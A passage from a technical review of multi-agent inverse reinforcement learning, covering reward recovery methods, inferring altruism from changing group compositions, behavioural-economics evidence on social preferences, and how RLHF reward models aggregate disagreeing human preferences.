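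MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL differed much more in the rewards they learned than in the behaviour they produced. In a competitive task, one agent headed for a landmark while an adversary had to guess which landmark and block the agent. Yu and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards, which is 1 when they lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. In cooperative navigation, the correlation for MA-GAIL was high early in training and then dropped, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This fits the theory that MA-GAIL's discriminators lose information about the reward as imitation improves.

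A correlation of 0.69 with the true reward is still far from full recovery, since a straight-line fit would explain only about 48% of the reward's variation. The experts were artificial agents trained on rewards the researchers wrote, so these tests provide no direct evidence about people.

### More agents

MA-AIRL becomes expensive as agents are added. Each agent's training uses a critic, a network that estimates how good the current joint action is for that agent, and each critic reads everybody's observations and actions. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, replaced these with critics that share an attention mechanism. For each agent, it weights the others by how relevant they are at that moment and passes on a weighted sum. The new method, MA-DAAC, also reuses old trajectories instead of discarding them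 after each update. It keeps MA-AIRL's discriminator and shaping term, so it makes the search faster without changing which rewards fit. (Mean-field methods handle much larger populations by replacing individuals with an average, which requires the agents to be interchangeable.)

Jeon and colleagues tested MA-DAAC with 8, 12 and 16 agents. Half were rovers that could move but did not know their destinations, and half were towers that knew the destinations but could only send messages. MA-DAAC learned faster than MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL at every size. Discriminators that saw only one agent's observations and actions did much better than ones that saw every agent's, because 50 to 200 demonstrations were too few for such a large input. But a reward learned with a single-agent discriminator cannot depend directly on anything that agent does not observe.

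In a more demanding test of the rewards, Jeon and colleagues discarded the trained policies and trained new ones on the learned rewards alone. MA-DAAC's rewards gave the best results in the large tasks, though performance fell as the number of agents grew.

They also considered rewards that ignore actions, which would have prevented the false bonus in the two-state example. Such rewards work poorly when each discriminator receives data from only one agent. In the communication task, the speaker observes only the colour of the target, which never changes during an episode. A discriminator that ignores the speaker's messages therefore has nothing to learn from.

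Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the reward correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported, and suggest that differences between the two implementations may be the reason. The demonstrations may also have contributed, because the experts always took the most likely action under their policy. Such demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much. More importantly, Jeon and colleagues found that rewards with a low correlation could still produce expert behaviour.

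Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) presented a simpler algorithm, which doesn't need to compute an equilibrium, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It estimates each player's policy from the recordings, then runs single-agent IRL on one player at a time while holding the others' policies fixed. They proved that the demonstrated policies form an approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards, provided that the single-agent method guarantees good imitation under every reward it considers.

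But each player's reward is averaged over the others' current behaviour, like the driver's −1.6, so it can give wrong predictions once the others change. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned this way led to undesirable behaviour when the other players changed. They obtained rewards that carried over to new settings only in special cases where behaviour determines the reward, including some auctions.

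### MAMQL

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAMQL, which learns the value of each agent's own action, averaged over the other agents' actions, without using discriminators. This value is the Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) of the general logit model. It directly determines the policy, so fitting the policy to the demonstrations also fits the values.

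The values in turn imply a reward, which comes from rearranging the maximum causal entropy formula. With β at 1, it is

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s) = ln Σ exp Q̄ᵢ(s, b).

A second network then learns an explicit reward that agrees with these figures.

The second step can lose individual preferences because it constrains only the average reward. Many combinations of rewards for a clear crossing and a collision would give the driver's average of −1.6. As usual, the demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping, since adding the same number to the value of every action in a state does not change the choice between them.

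Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on simulated experts. The algorithm needs a discrete set of actions, and according to Zhang and colleagues, its training also uses new behaviour generated in a simulator. It therefore cannot be used on most recordings of animals or people, because nobody has an accurate simulator for them.

### MA-UITD

Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD, published in October 2026, to work from a fixed set of recorded joint trajectories, without the transition probabilities or any way to try out new behaviour. The actions can be discrete or continuous.

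The method learns a set of features Φ(s) that all the agents share and a vector of weights wᵢ for each agent. Agent i's reward for arriving in a state is Φ(s) · wᵢ. The method also learns successor features, Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ), the feature expectations that follow a particular action, averaged over what the other agents do. For example, one feature might be 1 when two mice are close together and 0 otherwise. If a move towards its partner will keep a mouse close for exactly the next three time steps and γ is 0.9, this entry of Ψ is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. If the mouse's weight on closeness is 0.5, closeness adds about 1.36 to the value of that move.

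Training alternates between two objectives:

- The recorded action should have a higher value, Ψᵢ · wᵢ, than alternative actions. With continuous actions, the method samples the alternatives from other moments in the recordings.
- The successor features should be consistent over time, so that Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ) is close to Φ(s′) + γΨᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ), where s′ and a′ᵢ are the next recorded state and action.

The recordings already contain the other agents' actions and their consequences, so the method can average over many recorded steps instead of using a simulator. This averaging also assumes that each agent expects what the others actually do, as in QRE, although the general model allows any beliefs. If a mouse misjudged its partner, the method would estimate the mouse's reward incorrectly.

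Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with MA-AIRL and MAMQL on three simulated tasks with discrete actions. In the first, two agents cover two landmarks. In the second, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The third, called Gems, resembles the Stag Hunt. Each agent can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. The table gives each method's average score, with the correlation between learned and true rewards in brackets.

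| Task | Experts | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | −21.6 | −22.1 (0.64) | −28.1 (−0.14) | −21.8 (0.94) |
| Reaching a landmark | −7.23 | −7.89 (0.58) | −7.44 (0.00) | −7.32 (0.85) |
| Pushing the agent away | 0.72 | −0.04 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.56) |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 (0.23) | 2.59 (0.14) | 2.95 (0.71) |

MA-UITD did best throughout, probably in part because it restricts the reward to the states that the agents reach, which suits these tasks. Zhang and colleagues also chose the inputs to suit the tasks. When agents had to cover landmarks, for example, the reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks. The comparison is fair because all three methods had the same information, but an observer of real people would not know in advance which quantities matter.

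In the tests with continuous actions, MA-UITD was not compared with any other algorithm, and its results were more mixed. The correlation was 0.83 for covering landmarks but only 0.34 for the adversary. In Gems, its agents scored higher than the experts (3.98 against 3.34), which means that they did not behave like the experts.

### Mice foraging together

Zhang and colleagues then applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice. The mice in each pair got a reward only if they both went to the same zone of an arena, and over time one came to lead and the other to follow. The researchers let each mouse's inferred reward depend on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

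The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location. The followers' rewards rose steeply when their partner was close, while the leaders' changed much less with distance. At one short distance, the followers' reward was significantly higher than the leaders' (p = 0.026). Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaders pursued places and followers wanted to stay near the leader.

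Separate rewards are useful here because one pooled reward would have hidden the difference between the roles. The estimated rewards describe the behaviour well, but it is less certain that they reflect what the mice want. Five pairs is a small sample, and nobody knows a mouse's true rewards. A follower might care only about the food and stay close to the leader because the leader usually goes to the right zone.

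The form of the reward makes it hard to tell whether the mice value closeness itself or only as a means to food, even though the model takes later rewards into account, which should separate the two. The reward is a sum of separate terms for the two mice's positions and the distance between them. Such a sum cannot exactly represent the condition for getting food, which is that both mice are in the same zone, so closeness may serve as a substitute in the fitted reward. Testing the followers with a leader that often went to the wrong zone would help to show whether they value company or food.

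### What reward correlation measures

Researchers can calculate the correlation between estimated and true rewards only when they know the true reward, which in practice means in simulations. The correlation can also be low for an estimate that is as good as the true reward, and high for one that is badly wrong.

Suppose that a person in the two-state example gets 1 for staying in s₂ and nothing otherwise. The rewards for staying in s₁, moving to s₂, staying in s₂ and moving back are then 0, 0, 1 and 0. Adding the shaping term with Φ(s₂) = 5 changes them to 0, 4.5, 0.5 and −5. The correlation between the two sets is only 0.09 if each action counts equally, but both rank every policy the same way. This could explain how Jeon and colleagues got expert behaviour from rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones.

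In the Stag Hunt, an estimated reward can correlate highly with the true one and still give the wrong best response to a partner who hunts hare. In the first alternative to the true game, stag is better even when the other hunter chooses hare. If each hunter chooses stag 94% of the time, as under QRE with β at 1, the correlation between the true and alternative payoffs over their recorded hunts is 0.99. Both hunt hare in only 0.4% of hunts, so the payoff for that outcome, which determines the best response to a partner who hunts hare, hardly affects the correlation. This alternative does not reproduce the exact QRE frequencies, so a good fit might exclude it, but the correlation alone would not.

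Correlation also ignores scale, which matters when a system adds up several people's rewards. In cooperative tasks, a high correlation does not show that the algorithm has distinguished between the agents. For example, the three agents in cooperative navigation share one true reward, so a method that fitted a single pooled reward to all of them could achieve a perfect correlation.

Good imitation is also poor evidence that an algorithm has learned the right rewards. In Gems, half the demonstrations were cooperative and half competitive. MAMQL's agents reproduced this mix almost exactly, as 51% of the gems they collected were purple, compared with 50% for the experts. But the correlation between its learned rewards and the true ones was only 0.14. MA-AIRL's agents never collected a purple gem, yet the correlation for its rewards was 0.23. In the pushing task too, MAMQL imitated both agents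 better than MA-AIRL did, but its rewards correlated less well with the true ones.

Agents may also act partly out of concern for each other's welfare. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, MAMQL and MA-AIRL estimate the intrinsic rewards of such agents incorrectly.

Jeon and colleagues trained new policies on the learned rewards. This is a stricter test than either measure because it at least shows that the rewards can produce the behaviour without help from the original training. But if all the agents learn together in the same environment, rewards that mix an agent's goals with its partners' habits can still pass. A better test is to give an agent new partners and check whether its learned reward predicts what it does. Fu and colleagues learned rewards one player at a time, and these rewards fitted the original equilibrium but failed when the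 players changed.

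## Separating self-interest from concern for others

Ann and Ben often eat together, and Ann passes him a dish on 69% of the occasions when she could. With β at 1, this means that passing is worth 0.8 more to her than not passing. An observer can infer from how often Ben reaches for the dish himself that getting it is worth 1 to him. Ann may simply enjoy passing dishes, in which case her intrinsic reward for passing (what she wants for herself) is 0.8 and her altruism level (λ), the weight she puts on other people's intrinsic rewards, is 0. Or she may get nothing from the act itself and have a λ of 0.8. Any combination of intrinsic reward and λ that adds up to 0.8 fits her behaviour equally well, however many meals the observer watches.

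Seating Ann next to Cal, who gains nothing from the dish, separates the explanations. If she simply enjoys passing, she still favours it by 0.8 and does it 69% of the time. If she was passing only for Ben's sake, the 0.8 drops to 0 and she passes half the time. If she passes 57% of the time, both motives contribute, with an intrinsic reward of about 0.3 and a λ of about 0.5.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the inferred rewards. If a machine passed the dish for Ann, she would lose something she enjoys in the first case but lose nothing in the second. The difference also matters when a system decides for both of them, because its designers may not want to count Ben's gain a second time through Ann.

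### Effective rewards

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis of the University of Neuchâtel turn this comparison into a general method. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on its effective reward:

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ(s, aₖ), with the sum running over the other agents k.

Each r is an intrinsic reward, and dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average. An agent with a λ of 0 ignores the others. With a λ of 1, it gives their average reward the same weight as its own, and with a λ of −1, it wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself. The effective rewards sum to zero if every agent has a λ of −1 and are identical if every agent has a λ of n − 1, so the model includes certain zero-sum and fully cooperative games as special cases.

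Each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, so Ann can help Ben only by changing the state. For example, when she passes the dish, he gains once it is in front of him. Villin and Dimitrakakis do not consider this a restriction, because the state can record whatever the agents do jointly. When agents care about others, they care only about the others' intrinsic rewards, so Ann values Ben's meal but not any satisfaction he gets from helping her.

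### What regrouping identifies

Suppose that the agents follow a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and the observer knows β and every λ. Watching a single group still leaves one undetermined number per state for each agent's intrinsic reward, the same amount of ambiguity as for a single person. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as potential shaping. (Their formula is exact only if the agents ignore each other. A shaping term that leaves Ben's own choices unchanged can still change Ann's if she cares about him. The bonus averages over her usual actions, but the later deduction depends on what she actually does. Keeping her behaviour the same requires a further correction in each state.)

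Changing an agent's partners is like moving a single person to a new environment, because different partners change which states are likely to come next. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues still applies, with groups replacing environments and the agent's transition probabilities averaged over its partners' actions. Two groups pass the test if the partners in one behave differently enough from those in the other.

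If the observer knows that an agent is selfish, it can determine the agent's intrinsic reward up to a constant from two such groups. The reward of an agent who cares about others is harder to determine, because changes to its partners' rewards can hide a change in its own. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that the observer has to see every agent in two sufficiently different groups. This may require only one extra agent and three groups. For example, if three chefs work in pairs, three shifts are enough for each chef to work with both of the others.

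Their main theorem states that the same data also determine every λ exactly, so not knowing the altruism levels adds no ambiguity. If the observer doubled Ann's λ, halving Ben's reward would keep Ann's predicted behaviour the same, but it would make Ben's predicted choices less decisive than his real ones. Lowering Ann's reward for passing would not work either, because the reduction would have to be larger when she sits with Ben than when she sits with Cal, and she has only one intrinsic reward.

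However, the theorem's proof assumes that the partners' average rewards differ between states, a necessary condition that the theorem's statement leaves out. Suppose three cooks work in pairs, and each cares only about which of two tools they use, whatever is happening in the kitchen. Their choices of tool can affect what happens next, so the groups can pass the rank test. But an observer can measure altruism only where people can help or harm each other, and no cook can make another better or worse off, so every λ fits their behaviour.

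The argument about Ben's reward also depends on β, which Villin and Dimitrakakis assume is the same for everyone. If the observer gets this common β wrong, the estimates of λ are still right, because λ compares one reward with another and both change by the same factor. But the estimates can be wrong if β differs between people. If Ann's β is 2 and her λ is 0.4, she treats Ben and Cal as she would with a β of 1 and a λ of 0.8. An observer who assumes that everyone's β is 1 would therefore think she is twice as altruistic as she is.

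### Estimating altruism from recordings

The rank test is hard to check on real recordings, and an observer usually cannot choose who works with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore propose two Bayesian methods that combine whatever groups are available. Both start with a prior over intrinsic rewards, altruism levels and β, and update it with the recordings.

The first method, the direct reward posterior (DRP), takes a candidate set of rewards, computes a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for each group and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be. This is slow, and it assumes that each set of rewards has only one QRE, although the Stag Hunt can have more than one. If DRP computes a different equilibrium from the one the agents reached, it could reject the true rewards. The identification argument avoids this problem because its equations hold at every QRE.

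The second method, the policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP), first estimates each group's policies from the recordings. It then multiplies the prior probability of each set of candidate rewards by exp(−c × gap), where the gap measures how far the estimated policies are from equilibrium under those rewards, and c sets how strictly the method penalises that distance. Villin and Dimitrakakis try two gaps. The imitation gap is the Nash imitation gap with the bonus for randomising included. The stability gap, which is much quicker to compute, compares each agent's policy with the logit response to the others' policies.

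For example, suppose Ann passes Cal the dish half the time. If she enjoyed passing, she would do it 69% of the time, which gives a stability gap of 0.078. If she cared about Ben instead, the gap would be zero. With c at 100, this comparison alone multiplies the odds of the second explanation over the first by more than 2,000.

PORP tolerates departures from QRE but still uses QRE as the standard for rational behaviour, because both gaps are zero only at a QRE. Villin and Dimitrakakis nevertheless present PORP as not assuming that agents follow QRE. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether either gap captures how people are irrational.

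### Tests in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents took turns playing in groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either from one group or divided among all four groups. The table gives the error in the estimated altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

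| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | Not tested | 3.313 |

The true altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. If the random guesses were spread evenly over the same range, always answering 0 would score 0.5, which is better than both older methods. The best score, 0.024, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6.

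MAMQL and MA-AIRL cannot combine groups, so the one-group column is the fairest comparison with them. PORP with the stability gap still does better there, but by much less. Its improvement from 0.352 to 0.024 is good evidence for regrouping, because the total amount of data was the same. Its error on intrinsic rewards also fell by a factor of about seven.

DRP's result of 0.059 from one group is surprising, since one group's behaviour does not determine λ. The prior and the limits on reward size must have supplied the missing information, helped by the fact that the simulated agents did follow QRE. DRP was less reliable in four-player games, where its error grew with more recordings, perhaps because the equilibria became harder to fit. It also took about 16 times as long as PORP.

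The choice of prior mattered even with several groups. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards almost flat, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such choices than estimates of intrinsic rewards were. Both kinds of estimate were also less accurate when the agents behaved almost randomly or almost deterministically.

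### The cooking experiment

The second test was whether a system could use the inferred rewards to be kinder than the people it had learned from. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs to make tomato soup in a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The first chef's intrinsic reward was for delivering soup, the second's for both cooking and delivering it, and the third's for cooking it. The chefs could pass each other ingredients or get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the pot. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

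After inferring the rewards from 1,000 recordings, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one of the first two chefs with an AI agent. The agent pursued the inferred intrinsic reward of the chef it had replaced, plus its partner's inferred intrinsic reward multiplied by an altruism level that the researchers set between −8 and 8. The partner pursued only its own true reward. The researchers compared the partner's return with what it would have received if the agent had known the true rewards.

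The error in the partner's return, averaged over all altruism levels, was 0.025 with PORP's rewards from all three pairs, 0.330 with its rewards from one pair, and 0.450 with MAMQL's rewards. Raising the altruism level of the agent that used MAMQL's rewards did not help its partner, and in some cases made the partner do worse. An agent that gives great weight to a partner's reward does harm if it is wrong about that reward. For example, if a chef blocks the pot out of hostility, an observer might conclude that he likes standing there, and a helpful agent would then leave him the space and cook nothing. Behavioural cloning did worst, with an error of 0.548, because it copies a hostile chef's hostility.

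This is strong evidence that separating the two motives affects what a system does, but weaker evidence that the method can measure small altruism levels. PORP's altruism error in the kitchen was 0.008. If the scale is the same as in the random games, always answering 0 would have given a smaller error, about 0.001, because every true level was close to 0.

### What agents know about each other

The simulated agents satisfied the model's assumptions, including the assumption that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, but regrouping depends on new partners, who are often strangers.

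Suppose Ann cares about others, does not enjoy passing for its own sake, and wrongly believes that Cal likes the dish as much as Ben does. She then passes it to Cal 69% of the time, just as she does to Ben. The observer, who knows that Cal gains nothing, concludes that she enjoys passing and has a λ of 0. Observers are likely to make this kind of mistake if people assume that others share their tastes, a bias called the false consensus effect in psychology. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, studies cooperation between agents that do not observe each other's rewards, but an observer would still need to find out what each agent believed.

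### Does a person have one altruism level?

The model also gives each agent a single λ towards everyone. Behavioural economists have tested how far people's concern for others depends on how those others have behaved. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) reports 1,697 decisions by 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley, who played 29 simple games for money.

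In one game, player B chose between 400 for each player and 750 for player A with 375 for B. Helping A cost B 25 and gave A an extra 350. If rewards are proportional to money, B should help when λ is above 25/350, or about 0.07. When A had no choice to make, 48% of the Barcelona players and 50% of the Berkeley players helped. In another version, A could have taken 550 for each player but gave B the same choice instead, apparently hoping for the 750. Only 7% of players in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley then helped.

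B's options and their payoffs were identical in the two versions, so a fixed λ cannot explain the fall. Charness and Rabin call this fall "concern withdrawal". They found little sign that B's concern for A rose after A had helped B. Across the games in which B could pay to help A, 44% did so when A had made no earlier move, 36% after A had helped B, and 11% after A had hurt B.

Charness and Rabin also fitted a model to all of B's decisions. With a single weight on A's payoff, the best fit gives a λ of about 0.27, less than half the typical error of the best method in the random games. The single weight improved the log-likelihood from −593 for pure selfishness to −575. Allowing a different weight when B was ahead of A raised it to −528, because people cared much more about A when A had less than they did. Adding reciprocity as well raised it only to −523.

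The large effect of being ahead does not by itself refute a fixed λ. If extra money is worth less to someone who already has more, a person with a fixed λ would also favour the poorer player. The fall after A's selfish move is clearer evidence against a fixed λ because the payoffs stayed the same, even though reciprocity added less to the overall fit.

Public goods games raise a similar problem. Each player can keep their tokens or contribute them to a common project, which pays every player μ per token, with μ below 1. Contributing one more token changes a player's effective reward by

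μ − 1 + λμ,

if rewards are again proportional to money. This is positive when λ is above 1/μ − 1, which is 1.5 if μ is 0.4. The other players' contributions do not appear in the formula, so in a single round a person with a fixed λ should ignore them. But Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a meta-analysis in which 61.3% of people were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depended on what others gave.

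Hausladen and colleagues applied a form of IRL to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They first grouped players whose contributions rose and fell in similar ways, even if the changes came in different rounds. For each group, they then fitted a model in which players switch between intending to cooperate and intending to defect. About 21% of the players were "Switchers", who often went back and forth. A single λ fitted to all of a Switcher's decisions would average over the two intentions. Hausladen and colleagues also note that researchers have long disputed how much cooperation in these games comes from confusion about the rules, so a helpful act may be a mistake rather than a sign of enjoyment or altruism.

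The same person may pay to help others in one situation and pay to harm them in another. In dictator games, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, people typically give away about 20%. In ultimatum games, where the second player can reject the division and leave both with nothing, many people reject uneven offers. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) point out that neither a fixed positive nor a fixed negative weight on others' payoffs can explain both behaviours.

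Concern for others may still follow a stable pattern. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, sorted people into three types, and individuals' types were stable over time. One type put a large negative weight on others' payoffs when behind and was otherwise selfish. Estimating preferences for each individual instead of each type improved predictions only slightly. This suggests that an observer could replace the single λ with a few numbers that depend on who is ahead and how the other person has behaved. Villin and Dimitrakakis list altruism that depends on past events as a direction for future work.

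Such a model would need more varied data. The observer would have to learn Ann's intrinsic reward for passing and two altruism levels, one for people who have treated her fairly and one for people who have treated her unfairly. These three unknowns require at least three suitable partners. Ben and Cal could be two of them if both have treated her fairly. The third would have to be someone who has treated her unfairly and wants the dish.

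## What is learned when many people's behaviour is pooled

Many datasets don't record who did what, or contain too little data from each person to estimate anyone's reward separately. Researchers usually fit one reward to the pooled data, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi drivers. If the drivers all want the same thing and their behaviour differs only through random errors, pooling averages out the errors. If they want different things, the fit still returns one reward, and its meaning depends on the kind of data.

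### Teachers who nearly agree

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, studied the favourable case, in which people share one underlying reward with weights w\*. They assume each person has a noisy copy of these weights, wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ has the same distribution for everyone. Each person, or teacher, follows the best policy for their own weights, and the learner sees one trajectory from each and tries to do well under w\*. They justify the assumption with the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar, in which people share the rules but apply them imperfectly.

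The benchmark is a uniform mixture of the teachers' policies, which picks one teacher at random and follows that teacher's policy throughout. With enough teachers, the average feature totals in the data are close to the mixture's. Rewards are linear, so any policy that matches these totals does about as well as the mixture under w\*. The guarantee therefore covers both Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL. A sufficient number of teachers is

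n = 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

where d is the number of features, ε the permitted error in the return and δ the probability of exceeding it. The formula assumes that each feature lies between −1 and 1 and that w\* has length at most 1.

With 10 features, γ at 0.9, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 266,000 people, each observed for 44 steps. An error of 1 is about 3% of the largest possible return, which is 31.6. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 27 million people. These figures are upper bounds, and real problems may need far fewer people. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the number can be large, but note that an earlier system for ethical dilemmas used data from 1.3 million people.

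Matching the mixture is not the same as finding the best policy. Suppose people choose between three routes home, which have these scores for speed and scenery:

| Route | Speed | Scenery | Reward under w\* = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| Scenic | −0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

The balanced route is best under w\*. But if each weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, only a third of them prefer it, namely those who like both features and weight neither more than 1.9 times as much as the other. Another third take the fast route and the rest take the scenic one. The mixture therefore earns 0.7 instead of 1, and adding more people doesn't close the gap.

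The pooled reward is even less informative than the pooled policy. Maximum entropy IRL would return weights of zero, since these predict an even split. Zero weights give all three routes the same reward, although every individual has a favourite and the average of their rewards is highest for the balanced route.

The data can contain more information than this fit extracts. For problems with a single decision, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the underlying weights that would produce the observed split, given normally distributed noise of a known size. In simulations with 500 teachers and options much like these routes, the method almost always found the best option, even when few teachers chose it and picking the most popular option failed.

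Noothigattu and colleagues also claim that in some problems even unlimited data cannot reveal the best policy, so no algorithm can beat the mixture in the worst case. Their proof uses three actions like these routes and adds two more features, which could be quiet and safety. On these features, the fast route gets the balanced scores and the other two get the lopsided ones. The balanced route is therefore best if w\* depends only on speed and scenery, and the fast route is best if it depends only on quiet and safety. According to the proof, a third of the teachers choose each route in both cases, so the data look identical.

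This is true if people disagree only about the two features that matter in each case. But the theorem adds noise to all four weights, which makes the cases look different. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, 41% of people in the first case would take the balanced route, 24% the fast one and 35% the scenic one. In the second case, 24% would take the balanced route, 41% the fast one and 35% the scenic one.

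In fact, if the noise is normal and the observer knows its size, two rewards with different best actions can never produce the same choice frequencies. Switching from one reward to the other raises the value of some actions relative to the rest, so more people must choose one of those actions. The claim does hold when the observer doesn't know how people vary around the underlying reward. This is usually the case with real people, so the warning still matters.

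### Comparisons and the Borda count

Developers of language models pool a different kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers fit a reward to these choices and train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. They normally fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit choice rule with two options and β absorbed into the reward. They normally ignore who made each choice.

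Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of reward, and 40% prefer B by 10 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. But if everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the pooled fit gives A the higher reward by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

Less reliable choices would help, because people make fewer errors when they care more. When β is 1, the people who slightly prefer A choose it 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. A wins only 44% of the comparisons, so the pooled fit correctly favours B, though by 0.25 instead of 3.4. The pooled fit favours A when β is above about 1.6.

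*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US financial aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grants.

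Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other options. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, just as maximum entropy IRL matches feature totals. An option's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the options that win more often must have higher rewards. (This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any reward.)

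With three or more options, the Borda count can disagree with both the average and the majority. In this example, everyone picks the response they prefer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 55% of people | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to 45% of people | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Average value | 5.5 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| Average win rate | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, and A has by far the highest average value. The pooled fit nevertheless ranks B first, because people always choose B over C. It predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

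If C were not among the options, A would come first. This is a realistic problem because language models produce many versions of the same answer, and C could just be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that the learned reward can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the sample. They also note that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide opinion, which critics say rewards blandness.

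Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The rule would correctly choose A in the three-response example, but it would also choose A when 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

When no single reward matches the pooled data, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the reward whose predictions are closest to the observed choice frequencies, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The resulting ranking can therefore depend on which pairs are compared and how often, even if nobody's preferences change.

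A single Bradley–Terry reward can match the pooled choice frequencies exactly only if the odds are consistent. For example, the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. If the data fail this test, the model is wrong. If they pass, people may still disagree. With only two options, the data always pass, even when 60% of people prefer one option and 40% prefer the other.

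### When pooling recovers the average ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the average one if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. They also prove that no algorithm can recover the average ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, if the 40% who prefer B by 10 preferred it by only 1, A would have the higher average, but people who always pick their favourite would make the same choices.

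Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the bias in terms of people instead of options. When the differences between the compared responses are normally distributed, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of individual weights that gives more influence to people whose choices are less predictable. People with strong preferences choose predictably, so they have little influence.

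Their alternative, the sign estimator, finds the reward that predicts the most choices correctly. Unlike the usual fit, it is based on which option wins each pair, regardless of the size of the majority. They prove that this gives the average ranking if people's preferences are distributed symmetrically around the average, as many economic models assume. In a test on simulated people calibrated to real ones, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. That is a useful gain from a small change, but the proof depends on symmetry. The preferences of the 60% and the 40% are not symmetric, so if everyone reliably picks their favourite, the sign estimator chooses A too.

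Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement. They fitted rewards to a dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, then tested the rewards on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward fitted to the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the reward fitted to the helpfulness judgements and 25.1% for the reward fitted to both.

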